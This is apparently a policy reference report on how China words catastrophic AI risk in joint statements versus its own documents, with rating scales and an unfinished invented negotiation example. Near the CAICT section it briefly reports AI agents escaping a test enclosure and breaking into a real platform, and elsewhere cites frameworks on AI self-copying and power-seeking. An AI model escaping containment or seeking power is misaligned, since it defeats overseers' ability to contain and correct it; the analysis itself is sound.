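# AI safety language in China's bilateral joint statements with France, the UK and other states

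## Joint statements, AI risk and how to compare wording

Since 2023 China has agreed on texts about artificial intelligence with France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and several other states, most of them around leaders' visits. Over the same years the Chinese government has also published its own AI documents. Comparing the two sets can show whether China says more about catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk of very large harm from AI, when it writes with a partner than when it writes alone. If it does, then negotiating with Beijing can shift its stated position, and a foreign ministry has good reason to negotiate hard over a few words in a communiqué. If it doesn't, the joint texts mostly repeat what Beijing was already willing to say alone.

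In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a non-governmental Chinese institution that works on AI safety, saw signs of "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers". It cited China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, China's joint statement with France and its planned dialogue with the United States. That may be right, but a signature shows only that a government was willing to accept the wording. Judging whether its position has changed also requires knowing what it said before and what kind of text the wording appears in.

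### Four kinds of text

A joint statement (or joint declaration) is a text that two governments agree and both publish. It normally has no legal force. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, counts joint communiqués among the instruments that embody a political commitment without creating legal rights or obligations. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* says such documents may still carry "significant moral or political weight". Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported on work by the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law. The commission's drafting committee has provisionally defined a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The committee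 kept the words "as such" because such an agreement can still matter legally, for example as evidence of how states interpret a treaty. In practice, a promise that China makes in a joint statement is a political one, and breaking it would damage China's reputation.

A readout is one government's own account of a meeting, which the other side has not agreed. For example, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is Beijing's record of a meeting between officials on 20 May 2025. Two readouts of one meeting can differ widely. Quartz remarked that a reader of both accounts of the June 2020 EU–China summit might think the two sides had attended different meetings. After the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, Chinese officials called Taiwan the "most important issue" between the two countries, but the White House fact sheet left it out.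 The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) records that the White House publicised Chinese commitments on rare earths that Beijing's accounts omitted.

A topic's absence from a readout is also weak evidence that it wasn't discussed. A commentator in China-US Focus noted that one White House readout omitted the One China policy, the standard US position on Taiwan, but warned against concluding that nobody had raised it, since the policy is routinely restated at these meetings.

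An outcome list, which Washington usually calls a fact sheet, is harder to interpret because it looks like a joint text, but each side publishes its own, roughly parallel list. Webster's *After Obama and Xi meet, their governments tell different stories* compares the two lists from Barack Obama's last visit to China as president, in 2016. Both referred to what the two presidents had said about cyberspace a year earlier. The American list called these statements "cyber commitments" and specified that they covered the theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. The Chinese list called them a "consensus" (共识) and omitted commercial theft. Webster rules out a translation error, because the Chinese list uses the ordinary word for commitment (承诺) dozens of times elsewhere. The two lists did have identical language on Iraq. Negotiators very probably agreed on sentences that match in this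 way, while any other sentence gives only one side's version.

Finally, a unilateral text is a document that China issues in its own name, such as the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. These texts are the baseline for comparison because no other government had a say in their wording.

Of the four, only a joint statement shows what both sides accepted, though not who proposed which words or how much either side cared about them. Either side can also adopt the other's wording, as the White House did when its May 2026 fact sheet used Xi's new phrase "constructive strategic stability".

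### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The governments that met at Bletchley defined it as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and they included narrow systems that could cause harm. The models it covers therefore change as the technology advances. In May 2024 *The State of AI Safety in China* gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples of frontier models but excluded GPT-3, and none of the three would be considered frontier models now. Concordia AI also counted a specialised bioengineering model as frontier AI, but excluded the Go-playing program AlphaGo because it was narrow and low-risk.

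Diplomats who write about the gravest dangers of AI mostly mean misuse and loss of control. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for instance to break into computer networks or help make a biological weapon. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and it can happen without a malicious user. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the risks of AI systems that act on their own, and calls the loss of human control potentially "irreversible". Three of the co-authors, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, hold senior posts at Tsinghua University in Beijing. These ideas are therefore not exclusively foreign to a Chinese official who reads them in a partner's draft, which matters when judging what the partner has added.

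### One Chinese word for "safe" and "secure"

English separates safety from security, and people who work on AI rely on this distinction. *The State of AI Safety in China* defines AI safety as protecting people against harmful consequences of AI systems, and AI security as protecting the systems themselves against attack or theft. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全), which is also the second half of the Chinese terms for "national security" (国家安全) and "cybersecurity" (网络安全). In doubtful cases, Concordia AI translates the Chinese term as "AI safety/security".

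The English "safe", "secure" and "safe and secure" can therefore all translate the same Chinese word. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), the state news agency's English report from Bletchley, uses "AI safety", "equal importance to development and security" and "healthy and safe development". The standard Chinese phrases for all three use *anquan*. If one English text has "safe AI" and a later one has "safe and secure AI", the Chinese side may not have conceded anything, so the comparison has to use the Chinese versions.

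The word is also a loaded term in official language, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), because balancing development and security is one of Xi's core messages. For example, the body that China presented in early 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is called the "China AI Safety and Development Association" in English, but its Chinese name puts development first.

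In China's domestic rules, *anquan* often has little to do with catastrophe. In October 2023 a Chinese standards committee released draft security requirements for generative AI services. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* describes the draft as listing 31 items, such as content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination and breaches of commercial rules, without addressing frontier risks. A joint statement that mentions AI *anquan* without elaborating could mean risks like these or engineered pandemics, so one can't assume it refers to catastrophic risks.

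### The starting point: Bletchley, November 2023

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the resulting statement, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its central sentence begins "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and attributes this harm to the "most significant capabilities" of frontier models. Nearby sentences refer to intentional misuse, to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (systems that do something other than what people meant), and to cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The declaration does not define "catastrophic".

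The UK, not China, wrote that sentence, or at least circulated it first. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes a British draft dated 16 October. The draft's "significant, even catastrophic, harm" became "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the final text, which kept the strongest word. The draft also described AI systems that might "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", but the final text has only the blander "issues of control". The word "dangerous" appears four times in the quoted passages and nowhere in the declaration, which usually has "harmful" or "significant" instead. The two versions don't show which governments asked for these changes, and with 29 signatories it would be rash to credit or blame Beijing.

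Afterwards the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that China had "ended up signing the same communique that everyone else did". As his remark suggests, the declaration shows what Beijing would accept in a large group working from a host's draft.

Two Chinese media reports on the summit gave different accounts of China's position, and neither matched the wording of the declaration China signed. According to Concordia AI, Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who led the delegation, called in his speech for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's report of the delegation's position mentions people-oriented AI, "technology risk management and control" and a larger role for developing countries, but not catastrophic harm or the declaration. The reporter may simply have been covering the opening session. The next day, *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork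 for AI global governance* (2023), in the state-run, English-language Global Times, reported that China had signed a text on AI's "catastrophic risk to humanity". This is stronger than the declaration, which refers to a potential for harm from certain models.

### Two scales for comparing texts

Comparing wording by impression is unreliable, so this reference uses two scales of its own, which no government or institute uses. Risk level measures how specifically a text names a danger. Commitment level measures what the text binds its signatories to politically, even if not legally.

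| Level | Risk level (R) | Commitment level (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No danger named | No commitment |
| 1 | Unspecified "risks and challenges" | A shared view |
| 2 | A principle, such as human control or the prevention of misuse | An agreement to talk |
| 3 | A named catastrophic harm | A specific action or restraint |

The step from R1 to R2 needs explaining. A government that writes "AI should remain under human control" has stated a rule, and readers can infer the danger behind it. But the government hasn't said what would happen if the rule failed or how bad that would be, as it would have at R3.

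The Bletchley sentence about "serious, even catastrophic, harm" rates R3 on risk because the signatories attach the word "catastrophic" to harm from an identified source, the most capable models. A stricter reader might require a specific scenario, such as an engineered pathogen, which the sentence lacks. R3 still seems right, because a vaguer formula would not have needed the word "catastrophic". The same sentence rates C1 on commitment because it begins "There is potential for" and records a shared assessment without committing the governments to any action.

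The pattern reverses elsewhere in the declaration, where the signatories "resolve to sustain an inclusive global dialogue" in a sentence with no mention of danger (R0, C2). A bilateral text can do the same on a larger scale by setting up regular meetings of officials on AI without mentioning what might go wrong. If risk and commitment were averaged into a single score, these meetings would come out as middling, and so would a grave warning that includes no commitment. The two have different uses, since a warning puts a view on record that others can quote back at Beijing, while regular meetings let officials talk to each other directly.

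Some sentences are hard to rate. At Bletchley the governments also resolved "to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". That is more than talk, but it assigns no task, date or budget to anyone, so C2 is the safer rating. Later events support that rating. DigiChina recounts that China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but was not among the countries that committed themselves there to building a network of AI safety institutes. When that network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, China was not among its ten founding members. DigiChina does not settle on a reason, but says Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow or the organisers may have preferred like-minded partners. Either way, China's signature at Bletchley had not settled whether it would take part. Sentences about what others ought to do also get a lower C rating.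 The signatories "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to prevent misuse and issues of control, which is R2 on risk but only C1 for the governments themselves.

A text's rating on each scale is the highest level that any of its sentences reaches, so the Bletchley Declaration is rated R3 and C2. The levels only rank wording, so the distance from R1 to R2 may not equal the distance from R2 to R3, and adding an R level to a C level would be meaningless. Where two governments publish separate lists, each list needs its own rating. In the 2016 cyber case, the American wording reaches C3 because it names a restraint, while the Chinese "consensus" is rated C1.

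Bletchley also complicates the test. Once China had signed an R3 sentence, the phrase became agreed language, which a partner can reuse in a new text because Beijing has already accepted it. A later bilateral statement that repeats the phrase is therefore weaker evidence of a partner's influence than the same words would have been in October 2023. A later statement that stops at R1 or R2 falls short of wording China had already signed, but the partner may not have asked for more.

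## What China says about AI risk when it writes alone

China published its own position, the Global AI Governance Initiative, less than two weeks before its delegation signed the Bletchley Declaration. In November 2025 it sent the initiative to a United Nations commission on science and technology, in Chinese and English, along with three later texts: the Shanghai Declaration, a capacity-building plan and a governance action plan (China, 2025). In these texts Beijing addresses other governments. Over the same period a Chinese standards committee issued three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, written mainly for the companies that build and run AI systems. The committee names dangers that the diplomats leave out, so the baseline needs a separate column for each audience.

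The commitment scale also needs an adjustment for texts China writes alone, because they can't contain an agreement between states to hold talks. In these texts, C2 means that China declares itself ready to talk or cooperate, and C3 means that China commits to a specific action or restraint.

### The initiative of October 2023

In its Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议), China warned of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" (难以预知的各种风险和复杂挑战) without defining them. The strongest phrase comes later, where China asks developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' Chinese original, the phrase appears in the middle of a sentence about good engineering, alongside requests to make AI more explainable and data more accurate.

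China called on states to act together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and organised criminal groups. The initiative doesn't mention frontier models, biological or chemical weapons, or catastrophe. Its strongest language is in the opening paragraph, where the English version says AI governance bears "on the future of humanity". The Chinese (攸关全人类命运) carries more weight, since 命运 means fate or destiny, but the sentence is about the importance of governance and doesn't mention any harm. The initiative therefore rates R2. It reaches C2 on commitment because China supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

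### The formulas that keep coming back

Several phrases from the initiative return in later texts, and a foreign ministry that negotiates with Beijing is likely to meet them again.

The most frequent formula is a list of four qualities that AI should have: 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性. The Chinese nouns are identical in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the English translation changed from "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" to "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". In July 2026, Xi used a shorter list in his keynote at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), promising AI that is 安全、可靠、可控, or "safe, secure and controllable" in the official English. Here "secure" translates 可靠, which ordinarily means reliable, so even the English pair "safe and secure" doesn't always translate 安全 (*anquan*).

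"Controllable" (可控) may not be a promise of human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. This report therefore gives the four-part list, on its own, a rating of only R1.

English readers miss the most with the formula "equal weight on development and security" (坚持发展和安全并重). The 2023 translation is faithful: "equal emphasis on development and security". Xi used the same Chinese phrase in July 2026, but in the official English, China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". That reads as a strong statement about safety and loses the usual balance of the Chinese. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest document from the standards committee TC260, follows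 the phrase with a clause that makes promoting innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). Preventing risk comes next, as the work's starting point and goal.

Respect for sovereignty covers a different kind of danger, what states do to each other. In the initiative, China asked AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". In his 2026 version, Xi objects to "overstretching the national security concept" (泛化国家安全概念). These positions fit Beijing's complaint about American export controls. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) identified those controls and US blacklists of Chinese firms as the main grievance among the people they met in Shanghai. A sentence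 on security in a Chinese draft of a joint statement may therefore be partly about chip export controls.

Testing and assessment by risk level (风险等级测试评估体系) comes closest to an actual safety measure. It appears in the initiative and the Shanghai Declaration, and in a looser form in the 2025 action plan. China did not specify in any of them who would do the testing, what the levels are, or what would happen to a model that failed. The committee's 2026 framework has an appendix on principles for grading risks, so the documents for companies contain some of this detail.

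China's promises with numbers and dates are about capacity building, meaning help for developing countries to obtain and use AI. Its September 2024 plan promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. In July 2026 Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These C3 commitments oblige China to run courses and share software, but none restrains a Chinese AI developer.

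### Two diplomatic texts from 2024

The World AI Conference issued the Shanghai Declaration on 4 July 2024. Its status is a little unusual, because the "we" in it is the conference and the published text lists no signatories. It makes sense to treat it as a Chinese text, since the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office published the English version, *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), and Beijing later included the declaration among its own contributions to the UN commission.

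The declaration's strongest general phrase, eight months after Bletchley, was "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics" (前所未有的挑战，特别是在安全和伦理方面). Its section on safety begins with "data security and privacy protection". The only reference to human control is "human decision-making and supervision" (在人类决策与监管下), in a sentence about using AI to manage the risks of AI. The declaration is more specific about hacking and malware than the initiative, and it repeats the line about terrorists and criminal groups. It does not mention mass-casualty weapons, frontier models or AI that escapes control. It rates R2 for its language on preventing misuse and C2 for its many promises to cooperate, which have no tasks or dates.

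The AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced at the UN that September, has even weaker language on danger. In its most specific passage, China offers to work with others on "AI risks related to ethics, safety and security" (人工智能伦理与安全风险). The English version translates the single word *anquan* as both "safety" and "security". The plan rates R1, and C3 for the workshops.

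### What the standards committee tells companies

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, between the Shanghai Declaration and the capacity-building plan. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China describes the framework as part of the implementation of Xi's initiative, so the two series are officially connected. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the framework as applying mainly to the private sector (*AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, 2024).

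The difference in wording is large. The committee listed the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the possibility that AI could become uncontrollable. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, calls this China's first explicit scenario of a future loss of control. In Reuters' English paraphrase, the drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. That is clearly R3, and more specific than the Bletchley sentence. The commitment, however, is C1. The committee recommended working on explainability and sharing information about incidents, but AI Safety in China found few technical measures aimed at the gravest risks the committee had listed.

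The second version, from September 2025, went further. According to Reuters, the committee added that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come before AI starts to acquire resources and seek power. It also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which the 2026 version keeps (可信应用、防范失控). Experts were blunter than the committee in commentary on the regulator's website. One wrote of risks that threaten human survival and development. Another, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that the framework aimed to guard the "long-term survival of humanity", China Daily reported.

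The second version rates R3 and C1, like the first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, stressed that the document is not binding but thought it might preview technical standards and possibly regulation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives a less hopeful explanation, which is that the regulator has been in no hurry to write new binding rules since those on generative AI, and annual updates from its standards committee keep the regulator influential in the meantime.

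Beijing tells its own companies about AI that competes with humans for control but leaves this out of its diplomacy. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) records a partial explanation that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, gave in Paris in February 2025. She said that most people in China look at AI safety on two levels, the risks of applications and the risks that come with the development of the technology. She described laws and regulations for the first, and for the second she pointed to the initiative, China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration and scientists' contacts abroad. On this account, the second kind of risk is still something for experts to study, so a standards committee is a natural place for it. Another, simpler reason may be that a technical committee can revise its list of dangers every year with little political consequence,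 whereas words that a president or foreign minister has used become a national position.

### The diplomatic texts of 2025

China issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, ten months after the first framework. The tenth of its thirteen points is about safety. The plan warns generally of "unprecedented risks and challenges" (前所未遇风险挑战). Its strongest specific phrase is "prevent the misuse and abuse of AI technologies" (防范人工智能技术误用、滥用), with no mention of terrorists this time. The plan adds a call for governments to share information about threats and develop emergency responses (推进威胁信息共享和应急处置机制建设). It rates R2, and C2 because China backs an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI under the UN.

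The 2025 plan omits the sentence about human control and has only "safety and controllability" (安全可控). The omitted sentence can't have become unacceptable to China, because Premier Li Qiang said at the same conference that AI should always be under human control, according to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap*. China therefore used weaker language on control in two successive international texts, in 2024 and 2025, than it had in October 2023. A baseline drawn only from the most recent document would understate what China has said about human control on its own.

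The State Council Information Office, which publishes the central government's white papers, released one on arms control on 27 November 2025. According to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety in China, the government called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, those with both civilian and weapons uses, "increasingly prominent". According to the newsletter, this appears to be the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight that danger. On military AI, the government wanted weapon systems to stay under human control and repeated its commitment to avoid an arms race.

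The R3 rating is debatable because the phrase names a field rather than a harm, and a strict reader would stop at R2. But in a paper on arms control the harm is plainly chemical weapons, so R3 seems slightly fairer. The phrase is an isolated case, as the white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues don't mention AI-driven risks. AI Safety in China suggests that the government wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It also notes that Chinese government bodies have mentioned biological and nuclear risks from AI elsewhere. The promise to avoid an arms race sets no specific limit, so the commitment rating is C2.

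### A think tank that ranks loss of control low

Three days before the white paper, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) published a 58-page report on AI safety, described in the same issue of AI Safety in China. CAICT is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and is central to setting AI standards. Its report is the clearest Chinese explanation of why an official might take loss of control seriously and still do little about it now, though it is not government policy.

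CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the relevant technology. It gave high priority to severe, likely risks that already appear in current systems. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries got medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence, together with the emergence of self-awareness in AI, got "medium-low priority" because CAICT considered the severity very high but the near-term likelihood low and the technology immature. It called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

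CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Chinese companies and rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. In one test, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The report does not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president had spoken about it publicly.

CAICT's method has an obvious weakness. If a risk gains priority as it becomes visible in current systems, a risk that might be irreversible gets full attention only once it has begun to happen. CAICT's judgement of "low near-term likelihood" would also be harder to make today, although recent incidents are not the takeover it had in mind. In July 2026 escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around a test enclosure at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a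 senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), another version of the Reuters report.

Other Chinese experts go much further than CAICT. In the same month, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. It refers to risks to "even human survival" and proposes that governments be able to suspend dangerous experiments. AI Safety in China observed that the official accounts of the conference's main sessions don't discuss AI safety. The committee's report shows what Chinese experts can publish under official sponsorship, but it doesn't count towards the baseline because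 foreigners wrote part of it and no government body adopted it.

### 2026: Xi uses the phrase himself

On 17 July 2026 Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference for the first time. He repeated the 2023 sentence that AI must always be under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). Near the end he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xi had mentioned loss of control at a Politburo study session in January, but he was discussing future technologies in general.

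The standards committee TC260 made 防范失控 (preventing loss of control) a principle ten months before Xi used the phrase in his speech. Xi's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) also resembles the vocabulary of the committee, which used "inherent safety risks" as a category in 2024. The preface to the committee's 2026 framework in turn reproduces a passage of Xi's speech almost word for word. The dates don't prove that Xi's speechwriters took the phrase from TC260, but they do show that a warning can pass from a technical annex to the head of state within a year without negotiation with a foreign government.

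Analysts differ on how much Xi meant by his remarks on safety. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment in the way AI safety researchers do, and thinks the party may be moving towards a broader idea of human control that includes human judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, noticed that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks and now has a prominent place. She connects the change to Chinese models approaching the frontier. Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and concluded that proposals based on the risk of losing control of AI were unlikely to get far. In the same collection, Triolo quotes a leading AI safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Graylin's point about priorities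 and the researcher's about wording can both be true.

Xi's sentence rates at the top of R2. He named the failure but did not describe what it would look like or how bad it would be. Chinese regulators also use "loss of control" for much smaller problems. A May 2026 policy lists "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and requires developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. That policy has more force than anything in the diplomatic texts, but it would also cover an agent that deletes the wrong files. The speech does not mention weapons. Its C3 commitments are the training places and the weather system.

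Two government initiatives came out around the time of the conference, one on AI development cooperation and one from the CAC on the governance of AI agents. DigiChina's contributors highlighted lines in them about the Global South and "respecting diverse governance models", but none about catastrophic risk.

TC260 issued version 3.0 of its framework in Jinan on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). In the preface, the committee wrote that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency towards recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), in which models help to improve themselves. It called for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of the technology would "exceed human foresight and control" (超出人类的预判和掌控; literal translation). The committee raised this as a question, but it named both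 a mechanism and an outcome, which is enough for R3. The commitment is C1 again, because the framework consists of guidance for others.

The next day, when asked about warnings from American AI researchers, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun closely followed Xi's wording. He called for governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Two months after Xi's speech, the phrase had become a standard line for diplomats. Guo mentioned the committee's framework but not its point about self-improvement.

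### The baseline by date

Joint statements are written for an international audience, so the fair comparison is with what China alone had told that audience by the same date. The column for companies shows the stronger wording already available to Chinese officials at home. The table leaves out the Bletchley Declaration, because China signed it with other countries, and Xi's remarks at the White House in late September 2026, because he made them beside a partner.

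| By | Strongest wording for the world | Strongest wording for companies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "Always remains under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下), October 2023: R2 | No explicit loss-of-control scenario, by Reuters' account |
| End of 2024 | Unchanged: R2 | AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control; misuse for biological weapons (framework 1.0): R3 |
| End of 2025 | "Increasingly prominent" risks from AI and dual-use chemicals (white paper): R3, narrowly. On human control, still the 2023 phrase: R2 | A sudden leap in intelligence before AI seeks power; "preventing loss of control" as a principle (framework 2.0): R3 |
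| September 2026 | Xi: "forestall loss of control" (防范失控): R2. The chemical wording of 2025 remains the only R3 | TC260: recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升) that may outrun human control (framework 3.0): R3 |

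## How a bilateral text gets its words

Governments rarely explain how they wrote a joint statement. Most of the evidence comes from diplomats who talked to journalists, from archival records, and from the United Nations, which makes many of its drafts public. Almost all of it concerns trade, territory or war. Very little is public about how China and its partners draft texts on AI, but much of the procedure is probably the same as for other statements, since the same foreign ministries run the visits.

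### From the visit to the published text

A leader's visit or a summit sets the deadline for agreeing on a joint statement. The South China Morning Post's *Before a joint statement, a threat* describes in unusual detail the negotiations for the EU–China summit of April 2019. European negotiators wanted dates for market reforms that China had been promising for years, and at one point they threatened to walk out. Premier Li Keqiang was due in Brussels on Tuesday, and the Chinese team sent revised drafts on the Friday, Saturday and Sunday before. The EU got its dates, including a target of concluding an investment agreement "by the end of next year, or earlier".

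Mikko Huotari of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told the newspaper that the Chinese were "really keen" to have a statement, and a diplomat said it mattered less to Europe. A partner that can do without a statement can ask for more, and might get stronger AI wording out of Beijing this way. This doesn't work for every partner, because a European leader who visits China hoping for contracts may need a successful visit as much as the hosts do. The account also seems to come mostly from the European side, which had reason to present itself as tough.

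Either government can propose a full draft. When Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, was in Beijing in July 1971 to prepare a presidential visit, both sides presented drafts of a short joint announcement, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. On his next trip Kissinger brought a draft communiqué that stressed common interests. According to the Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communiqué* (2013), Premier Zhou Enlai rejected it because a text without the two sides' fundamental differences would have an "untruthful appearance". In later treaty talks with Japan, Chinese negotiators took the opposite position. A record published by the Wilson Center, an American research institute, shows them insisting that a joint statement or treaty should reflect only "the points in common". Negotiators who follow that second approach leave out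 any danger they disagree about.

It is less clear who writes the Chinese draft on AI. The candidates include the Foreign Ministry, which published Xi's 2023 initiative, the Ministry of Science and Technology, which led the delegation to Bletchley, and the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees the committee that wrote the strongest Chinese warnings. Within the Foreign Ministry, the arms control department is a plausible author because it also deals with cyber issues, but this is a guess based on its remit. If diplomats write the first draft, they will probably start from the diplomatic formulas rather than the committee's vocabulary.

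The one named participant is Zeng Yi, a Chinese Academy of Sciences professor who was also on the UN's AI advisory body. Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance* (2024) reported that he had "participated in the formation of the declaration" with France. Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance* changed this to taking part in "the drafting", which is more than the original supports. Zeng may have written some of the text or commented on someone else's. He told Global Times that the declaration was in line with China's own initiative, so at least one person close to the process did not present it as a concession.

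The two sides also decide which topics get their own declaration. AI got one when Xi visited France in May 2024. A separate text has room for detail, and if talks on it fail, the two sides can still issue the main communiqué. In a general communiqué, AI shares limited space with Taiwan, trade and Ukraine, and negotiators with a few lines and little time are more likely to use stock phrases.

Someone senior then has to approve the wording. In 2019, according to the South China Morning Post's sources, the EU insisted that the Chinese negotiators get its revisions cleared by Beijing's top leadership. A phrase that China's leader has already used in a speech should be much easier to clear. "Forestall loss of control" has probably been easier to clear since Xi used it in a speech in July 2026.

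Both language versions also need approval, and a single word can delay agreement. In the China–Japan talks of 27 September 1972, the two foreign ministers got stuck on "henceforth" in a sentence about when the state of war between their countries ended, according to a record also from the Wilson Center (1972). Differences can survive into the final texts. In the communiqué that established US–China relations in 1979, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan in English, but the Chinese verb is 承认, which usually means "recognises". A bilateral text has no neutral editor to correct such differences. At the UN, editors compare the six language versions after adoption and correct discrepancies, but they try to preserve deliberate vagueness, according to guidance from the United Nations (2018).

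Finally, each government publishes the text, normally in its own language and often in English. News reports add their own translations. Global Times wrote in English that France and China were promoting "secure, reliable and trustworthy" AI systems, while Digital Watch described the systems as "safe, secure, and reliable".

### Four things that can happen to a phrase

When one side wants a phrase that the other hasn't used before, the other may accept it, usually because it gives up little by doing so or because someone has already approved the phrase.

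One side may also ask for something in return. A possible example is the wording from the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. *Beijing Did Not Simply "Write the Script"*, a commentary in Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had spoken of "strategic stability" months earlier. Beijing's version made this a "constructive" bilateral relationship, and the White House then added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", which was missing from the Chinese accounts. The commentary reads this as bargaining in which both sides got words they wanted. That reading is partly inference, and because the words appeared in separate accounts, neither side had to accept the other's full version.

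Negotiators can also make a phrase vague enough for each side to read it its own way. The UN page *Drafting Resolutions* says that compromises in informal consultations sometimes leave the final language unclear. A large group can also state who holds a view. Delegates at the 2022 G20 summit told reporters that China and Russia opposed the word "war" for the invasion of Ukraine, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). The leaders' declaration kept the word but attributed the condemnation to "most members". Two governments have no majority to cite, but they can state their views separately, as the United States and China did in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, or find vaguer words.

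Negotiators may also drop the phrase. Specific obligations are especially likely to be dropped, because a government can later be caught breaking them. Lo, in *What killed US-China trade talks*, reported a former senior US official's view that the 2019 trade talks collapsed because Beijing had removed details of what it would have to do, though each government blamed the other.

### An invented negotiation

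In this invented example, a European country called Northland is preparing its prime minister's visit to Beijing. It proposes this sentence: "The two sides recognise that loss of control over frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and their officials will meet every year to discuss it." The Chinese side wants a sentence on respect for sovereignty and another on capacity building. The table rates one possible version of each result.

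| Result for Northland's sentence | What the two governments publish | Risk | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
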